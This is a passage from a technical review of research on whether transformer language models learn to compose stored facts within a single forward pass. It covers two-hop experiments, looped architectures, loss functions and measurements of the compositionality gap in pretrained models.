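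This matters for the wider hypothesis because the network is not directly trained to produce the intermediate result, 5. The training signal for that hidden step comes through the second operation, which the network has already learned. The proof does not show that the next-token loss would produce the whole circuit, because it covers a simplified model in which the adder and the first layer are already in place and the loss is computed only on the answer.

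The network also needed at least a quarter of the possible number pairs in its training data to learn addition in general. To handle questions with two variables, it needed about one such question for every five with plain numbers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a higher ratio of composites to single facts speeds up generalisation.

The detailed circuit comes from a single training run, although a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy. The task also makes the adder unusually easy to share, because the intermediate result is already in the prompt as a number and attention can deliver it in the same form as a direct operand. A function that computes its output, or recalls it from the weights, has to produce that form itself. The adder also never receives its own output, as it would in a sum of three numbers, so the experiment does not test whether one block can perform both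 the first and second steps of a chain.

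## Experiments on composing stored facts

In Exoo and colleagues' experiment, both of the adder's numbers were in the prompt. A stored fact has to come from the network's weights, and no rule can reconstruct it, since nothing in the name Virginia Woolf implies that she was born in 1882. Finding the birth year of the writer of *Orlando* takes two such lookups, one for Woolf's name and one for her birth year. Researchers call these lookups hops.

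### The two-hop design

Most of these experiments follow the design of Wang and colleagues, who generated a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to another random entity, which gives 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations, such as "*Orlando*, author, birth year", and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain.

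The training set includes every fact individually, but only 95% of the facts (the practised facts) also appear in two-hop questions. The other 5% are isolated facts. The practised facts form about 720,000 possible questions, of which the basic training set includes 273,600. The rest test held-out pairings. Questions made of isolated facts are a harder test, close to a held-out bridge test but slightly easier because the bridge has usually linked other facts. These experiments use an answer-only loss, so they provide little evidence about the next-token loss.

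An eight-layer transformer fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out pairings had not exceeded 9.2% by then. This accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps as the model took to fit the data. Such late generalisation is known as grokking. Accuracy on questions made of isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

With 18 two-hop questions per practised fact instead of about seven, the network reached 96.7% on held-out pairings before it had finished fitting the training set. But at that ratio, training covers about 95% of all possible questions, so few unseen questions remain.

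### One question, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues used interventions and the logit lens to trace how the trained network answers. Applied to "*Orlando*, author, birth year", their account has three steps:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the position of "author" takes in *Orlando* and looks up who wrote it. By layer 5, the logit lens shows Woolf at this position.
2. In the same layers, the position of "birth year" holds only the relation. Replacing *Orlando* or "author" with another token does not affect its activation at layer 5.
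3. In layers 6 to 8, the position of "birth year" takes in Woolf from the position of "author" and looks up her birth year, 1882.

The logit lens already recovered the bridge when the network had just fitted the training set. At that stage, changing the activation that held the bridge had little effect on the answer, so the network had probably memorised most answers to whole questions. The effect grew as accuracy on held-out pairings rose, which suggests the second lookup developed during the long delay.

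If Woolf's birth year is an isolated fact, the network lacks the second copy of it that the upper layers need. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 held the correct bridge and relation even when the facts were isolated, so the failure must come after layer 5.

A comparison task, such as deciding which of two people is older, supports this explanation. The network looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After long training, it also answered comparison questions about isolated facts. The failure on two-hop questions therefore comes from having to use one lookup's result in another, not from combining two isolated facts.

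Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. A curriculum reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

### Which hop can use an isolated fact

Wang and colleagues' hardest questions used isolated facts in both hops. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested each hop separately in the same kind of world.

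| First hop | Second hop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | learned after the network has fitted the data |
| Isolated | Practised | learned later still |
| Practised | Isolated | never learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | never learned |

In another run, Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of all training questions but kept them in the first hop. The network failed on test questions that needed those facts in the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. Similarly, with three-hop questions, the network could use isolated facts only in the first hop.

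The first hop has an advantage because a transformer's activation at one token cannot depend on later tokens. The activation at "author" is therefore the same in "*Orlando*, author" as in "*Orlando*, author, birth year", so training on the single fact shapes the activation that the two-hop question uses as its bridge.

This activation must also be in a form that the upper layers can use. To test this, Ye and colleagues copied it from one question into another and checked whether the network applied the second question's final relation to the copied bridge. The network almost never did so while it was still memorising, although the logit lens could already read the bridge for practised facts 92% of the time. Later in training, different facts with the same bridge produced more similar activations. This happened first for practised facts and then for isolated ones, and accuracy on the corresponding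 questions rose at about the same time.

The network could use isolated facts in the first hop when they made up 20% of the facts, but not 50% or 70%. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because the isolated facts take a form that the practised facts have shaped. That seems too dismissive, since a reusable first operation should produce results in the same form for all facts.

Ye and colleagues also trained a network on two-hop questions alone, without any single facts. It still learned to answer held-out pairings, though much later than with single facts. A network can therefore learn to compose through a bridge even if the training data never state the first-hop fact. In a third version, they removed the single-fact statements of the practised facts but kept those of the isolated facts. Early in training, the network could answer some of the missing single facts. It then lost this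 ability while its two-hop accuracy continued to rise, as one would expect if it had switched to its own internal representation of the bridge.

### People who never appear in a combination

For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, which are much closer to ordinary text than meaningless symbols are. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might be about the birthday of someone's friend.

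Karmim and colleagues divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, and chose each person's friend and enemy from the same group. They trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. Held-out people therefore never served as bridges in training, which makes this a true held-out bridge test.

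With biographies alone, the network answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the exposed group but left it at 1% for the held-out group. Networks with 124 million to 774 million parameters all failed in the same way.

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of extra pretraining text about exposed people, written as ordinary sentences or as triples of subject, relation and object. Some two-hop text named the bridge ("her friend Y, born in May") and some omitted it ("her friend was born in May"). The exposed people in the table are those the researchers left out of fine-tuning.

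| Extra text | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, two-hop | Held-out, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, bridge omitted | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
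| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All formats | 71% | 1% | 80% |

Some formats made the networks forget single facts about held-out people, but forgetting does not explain the failure on two-hop questions. A Llama-style network trained with bridge-free triples correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people but only 1% of two-hop questions.

Training on text that named the bridge, which is the intermediate result, did not by itself help the model answer without it at inference. This is probably because the answer takes only one more lookup once the bridge is in the text, so training doesn't teach the network to do two lookups in one pass.

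The scores for exposed people may overstate how well the networks composed facts, because the pretraining text included two-hop statements about these people and the networks could have memorised the answers. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the networks learned associations specific to each person instead of a reusable method. They conclude that exposure to compositional contexts is necessary, but the text presented held-out people the same way in all nine of their formats.

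### What the upper layers learn from single facts

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Anchor Function*, studied why training on a single fact does not produce the second copy. They reproduced Ye and colleagues' pattern and examined how the layers above the fifth handle a single fact. When the input is "Woolf, birth year", the lower layers have found 1882 by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Woolf and have to find 1882 themselves, which training on the single fact never taught them to do.

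To check this, Zhang and colleagues used a linear map to predict the network's final activation from its layer-5 activation at the last relation. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts, which supports their account, but much less accurate for two-hop questions. The two-hop result adds little evidence, because in Wang and colleagues' circuit the layer-5 activation at that position does not yet contain the bridge and so cannot determine the answer.

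Their retraining experiment is more convincing. After normal training, they trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, supplying the entity and relation as hidden activations instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on two-hop questions with an isolated fact in the second hop, even though they added no two-hop questions to the training. Giving the upper layers a usable copy of the facts thus repaired much of the failure, as did using a looped network.

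### Single facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, obtained full generalisation in an ordinary transformer by changing only its training data. They gave each single fact both in its usual form, "Woolf, birth year", and with a meaningless placeholder in front, "placeholder, Woolf, birth year". In this second, position-aligned form, "birth year" comes third, as it does in a two-hop question, and Woolf is in the position where the bridge would form. Isolated facts also appeared in this form, but still never in a two-hop question.

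In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on questions made of two isolated facts eventually reached 100%. Without the position-aligned facts it stayed near zero. In the usual world of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto also changed one part of the data at a time:

- With only isolated facts in the new form, the network failed on isolated questions.
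- With all the practised facts but only some of the isolated facts in the new form, it succeeded partly in the small world and failed in the large one.
- Without any two-hop questions, it failed on practised and isolated facts alike.

Changing the form of the data removed the cause of the earlier failures. The result is consistent with those failures, since the network still failed when its data had the usual form, but it shows that some conclusions drawn from them were too broad. Ye and colleagues inferred that a network can use a fact in the second hop only if the fact appeared there in a training question, and Karmim and colleagues inferred that people must appear in compositional contexts. In Venuto and Venuto's small world, single facts in a suitable form were enough if the network learned from other facts how to compose.

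It is less clear why the new form works. The placeholder does not force the network to store a fact in its upper layers, because the lower layers could look it up as before. Venuto and Venuto suggest that practised facts connect the new form to the second hop, and that isolated facts in the same form then go through the same computation. They measured only accuracy, so they do not show where the network stored the facts. Varying a fact's position in ordinary text may not have the same effect. Karmim and colleagues used five paraphrases of each biography, with the attributes in different orders, and their networks still failed on held-out people.

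### Facts taught by fine-tuning

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether pretrained models, which may already have learned to compose other facts, could compose new facts learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included both facts of every chain in separate documents, with 30 phrasings of each fact, but two-hop questions for only 450 chains.

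On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts and usually combined them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered in one pass, they did no better than chance. This is expected from the earlier experiments, because the bridges in these chains had never served as bridges in training. Balesni and colleagues also note that each bridge appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop question, which may favour memorising.

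Balesni and colleagues then tried to put the facts in the right order inside Llama 3 8B. They trained first-hop facts into roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers and second-hop facts into the next 12, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. Its one-pass loss on the test chains stayed close to chance, so having a copy of the second fact in later layers is not enough. The model had learned Hay's birthplace from the written name "Hay", but in a two-hop question Hay is the internal result of the first lookup. They suggest that a representation suited to outputting a name may not work as the input to another lookup. Zhang and colleagues' retraining, which did help, gave the upper layers their inputs as hidden activations.

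When both facts of a chain appeared in the same document, the fine-tuned model answered some two-hop questions in one pass. This may not be composition. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model a direct association between them. Models also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated chains, but there the model could use attention to get both facts from the prompt instead of retrieving them from its weights.

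The best evidence for composition came from joining a new fact to one that the model had learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions that also required an old fact, such as who created that language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions in one pass. The people's names gave no clue to their favourite programming languages, and the answers to those questions had never appeared in training. A few other questions may have been guessable from names, since one invented person born in Finland is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

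Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it. It fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the first hop can be new if the second is practised, because the model may have used the old facts as second hops many times during pretraining. If this is the reason, the model should fail when the old fact comes first and the new one second, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

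## Experiments that change the loss or the architecture

Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer to use isolated facts by changing only the form of its training data. Other researchers have changed the architecture or the loss. Changing the architecture can show whether the failures on isolated facts come from the missing second copy, and changing the loss tests whether next-token prediction causes a model to compose.

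### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers more than once. If f is the whole stack of layers and h⁽⁰⁾ holds the token embeddings, two passes compute

h⁽¹⁾ = f(h⁽⁰⁾), then h⁽²⁾ = f(h⁽¹⁾)

and the network reads its answer from h⁽²⁾. For "*Orlando*, author, birth year", the first pass can find Woolf. The second pass can then find 1882 using the same weights that learned her birth year as a single fact, so one copy is enough.

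In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in a world of the same size as Wang and colleagues', with the same number of two-hop questions and a loss on the answer alone. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, never learned to answer questions made of isolated facts. The four-layer looped network did, converging after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. It first memorised the training set, then learned to answer held-out pairings almost perfectly, and only then began to use isolated facts. The ordinary transformer failed at the second hop, as Wang and colleagues' had. Zhang and colleagues, who traced that failure to the upper layers, found that larger looped networks used isolated facts better, probably because the smaller ones lacked capacity.

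Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on longer chains in a smaller world, adding a hop each time a network reached 95% accuracy. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. We would expect this if the slow part is discovering a lookup that the network can repeat. Networks trained on at most 12 hops could answer questions with up to 19 if they ran more passes than in training, but too many passes made the answers worse.

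Xu and Sato (2026) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a large enough looped transformer can evaluate a graph of operations in a number of passes proportional to the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. Their construction for a model that writes its steps needs a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds. For g(f(x)), both counts are two, so looping has no such advantage. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

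### A bridge in the wrong form

Sharing the layers did not solve the problem in *DiscoLoop*, which used a harder test. Its world has two halves, each with 500 entities and 5,000 single facts. The halves use the same 50 relations but have no entities in common. Training covered all the single facts but two-hop questions from only one half, so no entity in the other half served as a bridge during training. A plain looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of held-out pairings in the practised half and only 8.3% of questions in the held-out half.

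The logit lens could read the bridge in both halves, but the activation that held it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge's token embedding, the vector that represents the same entity when its name is in the input. The network had learned "Woolf, birth year" with Woolf's token embedding as the input, but its second pass received a rather different vector. To test whether this mattered, the researchers mixed in the embedding e(b) of whichever token the logit lens ranked highest, without retraining the network:

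h ← (1 − α)·h + α·e(b)

With α = 0.1, accuracy in the held-out half rose to 25.9%. With α near 0.5, it approached 100% in both halves. This is strong evidence that the form of the bridge caused most of the failure, because the intervention used the network's own prediction and added no new facts.

The DiscoLoop architecture makes a similar correction at every position. Between passes, it averages all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the network predicts, and adds the result to the activation. *DiscoLoop* reports near-perfect accuracy in both halves. On three-hop questions in the held-out half, the DiscoLoop network reached about 65%, while a plain looped network stayed near zero. The researchers also pretrained 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. The DiscoLoop model averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, against 49.3 for a plain looped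 model, but this small gain is weak evidence about composition.

### Passing the bridge on as a token

Kohli and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer, as did the *DiscoLoop* experiments with symbolic facts. Zhang and Chen wanted to know whether such results survive the next-token loss. They turned the two-halves world into short sentences, with one token for each entity and relation:

- Single fact: "*Orlando* 's author is Woolf."
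- Two-hop: "*Orlando* 's author 's birth-year is 1882."

The training set contained all 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop sentences from the practised half. A plain looped transformer, an eight-layer transformer and their own implementation of DiscoLoop never answered more than 1.2% of questions in the held-out half, whichever loss they used. A comparison of losses needs a network that can succeed under at least one of them, so Zhang and Chen built a family of looped networks called Baton. In the two-hop sentence above, a Baton network is designed to work as follows:

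1. In the first pass, a state at the second "'s" predicts Woolf.
2. Between passes, the network turns this prediction into a token embedding, using the same weighted average as DiscoLoop, and stores it in an extra slot.
3. In the second pass, the position of "is" reads Woolf from the slot, combines it with "birth-year" and predicts 1882.

The variants differ in which state predicts the bridge. Baton-H uses the ordinary state at that position, which the next-token loss also trains to predict the next word. Baton-Q₀ uses a separate state that is not trained to predict the next word. It starts from the embedding of "is", which encourages the network to treat "*Orlando*'s author" as it would in a single-fact sentence. Baton-Q is similar but stores the bridge one position earlier.

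The table shows accuracy on the held-out half, averaged over four to six runs. Peak accuracy is the highest average over any 250 epochs, and final accuracy is the average over the last 500 of 3,000 epochs.

| Network | Answer-only, peak | Answer-only, final | Next-token, peak | Next-token, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three baselines | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% |
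| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Changing the loss made a large difference even with the same network and sentences. Individual runs of Baton-Q₀ under the next-token loss ended between 14% and 86%.

### Three conditions for using unfamiliar bridges

Zhang and Chen propose that a network needs to meet three conditions to generalise to held-out bridges:

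- Both hops use the computation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge enters the second hop as its token embedding.
- The position that gives the answer cannot read back its own answer from the first pass.

The eight-layer transformer does not meet the condition on shared computation because its two hops use different layers. Baton-H meets it under the answer-only loss but not under the next-token loss. The next token after "*Orlando* 's author 's" is "birth-year", so this loss trains the state at that position to predict a relation instead of Woolf, and the slot receives the wrong content. The plain looped transformer does not meet the condition on the bridge's form because it passes the bridge on only as a hidden state.

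The condition on reading back an answer matters because a network that has memorised a training answer can produce it in the first pass and copy it in the second. Training on that question then no longer exercises the second lookup. DiscoLoop allows this copying because it adds the decoded prediction at every position, including the one that gives the answer.

Baton-Q has a subtler version of the problem. In single-fact sentences, its extra slot holds the answer, and the model can copy it from there at the position of "is". Under the answer-only loss, about a third of single-fact answers in the held-out half depended on this slot at epoch 500, and nearly all did by the end of training. Meanwhile, the ordinary lookup weakened, although the second hop still needed it.

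Zhang and Chen tested each condition by making one change to one variant. When they removed only the "birth-year" target from Baton-H's next-token loss, its peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, though its accuracy later fell to 6%. When they stopped Baton-Q from reading the slot it copied from, its final accuracy under the answer-only loss rose from 29% to 80%. When they made Baton-Q₀ pass on the bridge as a hidden state instead of a token embedding, its peak accuracy under the answer-only loss fell from nearly 100% to 2%, though it still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of questions.

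The test of the bridge's form is the most persuasive of the three, because Zhang and Chen predicted its outcome. The other two tests repaired failures that had helped suggest the conditions. The result of the bridge test also agrees with that of the realignment experiment in *DiscoLoop*.

The two studies disagree about the DiscoLoop network itself. Zhang and Chen ran it 32 times, and it never generalised to the held-out half. When they replaced the prediction added at the answer position with a wrong entity, the network answered every test question with that entity, which confirms that it was copying. Two runs without the addition at this one position reached 97% and 100%. Zhang and Chen do not know how the original runs avoided copying, and they note that *DiscoLoop* does not specify the network's size or training settings for this task.

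The plain loop's failure is also consistent with Kohli and colleagues' success with one. Their training set had about seven two-hop questions per single fact, while Zhang and Chen's had one, or two counting only the facts in the practised half. Kohli and colleagues also isolated only 5% of the facts, so most of the bridges in their test had already served as bridges for other facts. When Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-hop sentences, their plain loop answered all the held-out pairings under the answer-only loss but never more than 7.2% of questions in the held-out half.

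### Splitting the next-token loss

Only the next-token loss has targets before the answer, and at three of these positions the preceding text does not determine the next token. After "*Orlando* 's", any of the book's ten relations could follow. After "*Orlando* 's author", either "is" or "'s" could follow. After "*Orlando* 's author 's", any of Woolf's ten relations could follow.

Zhang and Chen know exactly how often each continuation occurs, so they can split the gradient at these positions. Let q be the network's predicted probabilities and let e be 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. Let p_train be the frequencies in the training set, and p_ref the probabilities from a reference predictor that knows the relevant facts but treats all entities alike. Then

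q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

Suppose the training set continues "*Orlando* 's author 's" once with "birth-year" and once with "employer". For "birth-year", p_train is 0.5 and p_ref is 0.1. If the network gives it a probability of 0.3 and it is the next token, the split is

0.3 − 1 = 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.7

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the negative total raises the probability of "birth-year". The reference term (0.2) lowers the probability towards 0.1. The memorisation term (−0.4) raises it, because this training set happens to contain only two continuations. The sampling term (−0.5) depends on which of the two sentences the network is currently training on, and averages to zero over the training set.

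To remove these terms from Baton-Q₀'s training, Zhang and Chen used a set of probabilities instead of the actual next token as the target at each of the three open positions. They kept all other targets the same, except in answer-only training, which has no targets before the answer.

| Target at the open positions | Terms that remain | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token | reference, memorisation, sampling | 78% | 49% |
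| Training frequencies | reference, memorisation | 93% | 73% |
| Reference probabilities | reference | 93% | 58% |
| None (answer-only loss) | none | 99% | 99% |

Removing the sampling term raised peak accuracy and delayed the decline. Removing the memorisation term as well brought no further improvement. Accuracy still fell when the targets contained no accidental features of the training set, so memorising such features cannot be the only reason for the decline.

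The target after "*Orlando* 's author 's" accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. When the open positions used reference probabilities, removing only this target kept final accuracy at 99%. Adding only this target to answer-only training lowered final accuracy to 37%. With the actual next tokens, removing it raised peak accuracy to 96% but left final accuracy at 61%, so other targets contribute too. Such targets are probably common in real training data, because ordinary text often describes a person and then mentions something about them.

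### Where the accuracy goes

At the end of training, in 17 of 18 runs with the three kinds of target, Baton-Q₀'s first pass still identified the correct bridge for at least 86% of questions in the held-out half. The model also answered every single-fact question about that half correctly. When Zhang and Chen put the correct bridge in the slot, accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points. The model therefore lost accuracy mainly in the second hop, at the position that gives the answer. Most of the loss occurred before the last feed-forward block of the second pass. The model still answered questions about the practised half.

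This pattern resembles the compositionality gap. It is unknown what changes in the second hop. Zhang and Chen resumed training from epoch 2,000 with no weight decay, with a constant learning rate, and with smaller optimiser steps for small gradients. Each change helped in some runs, but none prevented the decline.

These results mostly count against the causal claim. The network could learn to compose from the answer token alone, and learning to predict the rest of the sentence made this ability less stable. But every run of Baton-Q₀ acquired the ability under the next-token loss, so the loss did not prevent composition altogether.

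The experiments also cover only one sentence template, two hops and networks with about 3.4 million parameters. In natural text, the words before an answer vary, so a state that starts from "is" may not be enough. With rotary positions, a widely used way of encoding word order, networks trained with the answer-only loss also lost some accuracy, ending at 82%, compared with 35% for the next-token loss. Doubling the number of two-hop sentences lowered Baton-Q₀'s final accuracy under the next-token loss from 52% to 29% across four matched runs.

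### A looped language model

Ouro is a family of language models pretrained with the next-token loss that run their layers four times per token. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested two of these models on small puzzles. Each prompt states which box each of four people has and what colour each box contains, then asks for the colour in one person's box. The models chose among the four colours.

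The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 58.3% correctly after one pass and 93.8% after three. The 2.6-billion-parameter model rose from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both were almost perfect at the single steps after one pass, so the later passes mainly helped them combine the steps.

Mu and Wang then took the queries at the final position in the third pass and inserted them into the first. Queries are the vectors each attention head uses to select which positions to read from. Among questions that the third pass answered correctly, this swap corrected 90% of the smaller model's first-pass errors and 97% of the larger one's. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing.

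Moving these queries from one puzzle to another tests whether they carry the bridge. Suppose Bob has box D in the first puzzle and box A in the second. If the first puzzle's queries carry the bridge, inserting them into the second should make the model report the second puzzle's colour for box D. This was the most common result, at 45% and 48% in the two models, while the first puzzle's answer appeared in only 13% and 8% of cases. However, the bridge explains fewer than half of the responses, and in the larger model about a third matched the position of a line in the prompt instead.

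The result shows that a looped model trained with the next-token loss can use a bridge across passes when every fact is in the prompt, but not that it can do so with stored facts. On natural questions, the inserted queries helped only the larger model, and the gain was smaller. The study also did not include an otherwise identical model without loops, so it cannot show how much of the ability comes from looping.

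### Adding a loss on the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added to the next-token loss instead of removing parts of it. A small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer state, h, and the next token, and learns to predict the next final-layer state. It can repeat this to predict several states ahead. The full loss is

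L = L_next-token + λ₁ · L_state + λ₂ · L_KL

L_state measures how far the predicted states are from the actual ones. L_KL measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from the predicted states differ from those computed from the actual states. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. The extra network is used only during training, so the transformer runs as before at inference.

The aim is for h to become a belief state, a summary of the text so far that is as useful as the full text for predicting everything that follows. Teoh and colleagues prove that h must be a belief state if it yields exactly the right next-token probabilities and the extra network predicts each next state exactly. In that case, h gives the probabilities of the next token, h and that token together give the next state, and that state gives the probabilities of the token after that. Repeating these steps gives the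 probability of any continuation.

The next-token loss alone does not guarantee that a transformer forms a belief state, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them. After "*Orlando* 's author 's", the final layer only has to predict which relation comes next. A belief state must also contain enough information to predict 1882 if the sentence continues with "birth-year is". The state could hold that information as a representation of Woolf, the bridge entity, but it could also hold a separate answer for each of her relations. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the network represents Woolf or applies a second operation to her.

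Teoh and colleagues tested the method on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the hidden structure is the street map. The table compares the method with next-token prediction and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future tokens at once.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns on familiar kinds of route | 100% | 100% | 100% |
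| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Same continuation after different routes to the same place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the hidden states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Robustness to detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

All three methods predicted the next turn equally well but produced clearly different hidden states. This confirms that good next-token prediction leaves much of a network's internal structure undetermined. Multi-token prediction also produced most of the improvement over next-token prediction, so the improvement may come mainly from predicting further ahead. The clearest advantage of predicting hidden states was that the network more often treated two routes to the same place alike. Teoh and colleagues also report gains in reasoning, planning and language modelling. Korchinski and colleagues' sample-size theory, which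 favours latent targets, concerns grammars and does not predict the size of any of these gains.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Answer-only training shows a network the correct answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes solutions and an automatic checker marks only the final answer of each. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses when this training leads a model to the correct intermediate steps.

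In their theory, the model already has a fixed set of operations. At each of S steps it picks one, which writes the next token, and the model has to learn which operation to pick at which step. For a given operation and step, they define the task-advantage ratio

ρ = P(correct answer | operation picked) / P(correct answer | operation not picked)

They prove that the average update to the model's preference for an operation is proportional to

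P(picked | correct answer) · (1 − P(picked)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

Training therefore favours an operation when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. If, at every step, ρ is at least 1 + α for the correct operation and below 1 for all others, and this remains true as the model improves, then the number of updates needed to learn the whole chain grows roughly as (1 + 1/α) · S².

The size of α depends on whether a partly correct chain helps. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, α is at least 1, however long the chain. It is far smaller in Malach's problem, where the model must determine whether an unknown subset of d bits has an odd or even number of ones, this time without the correct steps in the training text. At each step, the model decides whether to include a bit. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice helps only if the other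 d − 1 choices are also correct. For a model that starts by guessing, α is therefore 1/2^(d−1). With 20 bits, α is about 0.000002, and learning is impractically slow.

The starting model can also determine which chain wins. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing "1, 1" is always correct, while "2, 2" is correct only when the prompt is 1. Any other pair is wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If it begins with 1, it succeeds with probability p. If it begins with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Beginning with 1 has the advantage only when

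p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3

Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model starting above this threshold learns the correct chain, while one starting below it converges on "2, 2" and stays at 50% accuracy.

The model in this theory writes its intermediate steps as tokens and carries out one operation per forward pass. It learns from the rewards how to choose between operations, but not how to carry them out. The theory therefore shows when a model can discover an unlabelled chain of steps from final answers, but it does not cover a model that has to carry out the whole chain in a single pass.

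## Studies of pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have learned from ordinary text, as the hypothesis assumes. Researchers seldom know everything that text contained, so they have to judge from a model's answers and activations whether it composes separate operations.

### How often models fail to combine steps they know

Press and colleagues documented the compositionality gap in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it in newer models on 18 tasks. Nine require recalling two facts in sequence, such as a park's country and then that country's capital. Three require translating a word's antonym, and four involve arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling the result. The other two are reversing a word without its final letter and naming a colour after rotating its hue. Each prompt contains ten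 solved examples and a new input, with no description of the task.

Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to combine the steps in 20% to 100% of the examples where it got each single step right. Across tasks, how often it got the single steps right did not correlate with how often it also combined them correctly (r² = 0.00). Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples per task.

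| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

The last two rows compare a model that answers directly with a reasoning model of the same generation, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure progress in one-pass composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick add that o4-mini is proprietary, so the cause of its improvement is hard to identify. In the Llama and OLMo families, each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

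The prompt format causes some of the gap. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Large models probably fail on some examples because they have not recognised the task, even though they could do it.

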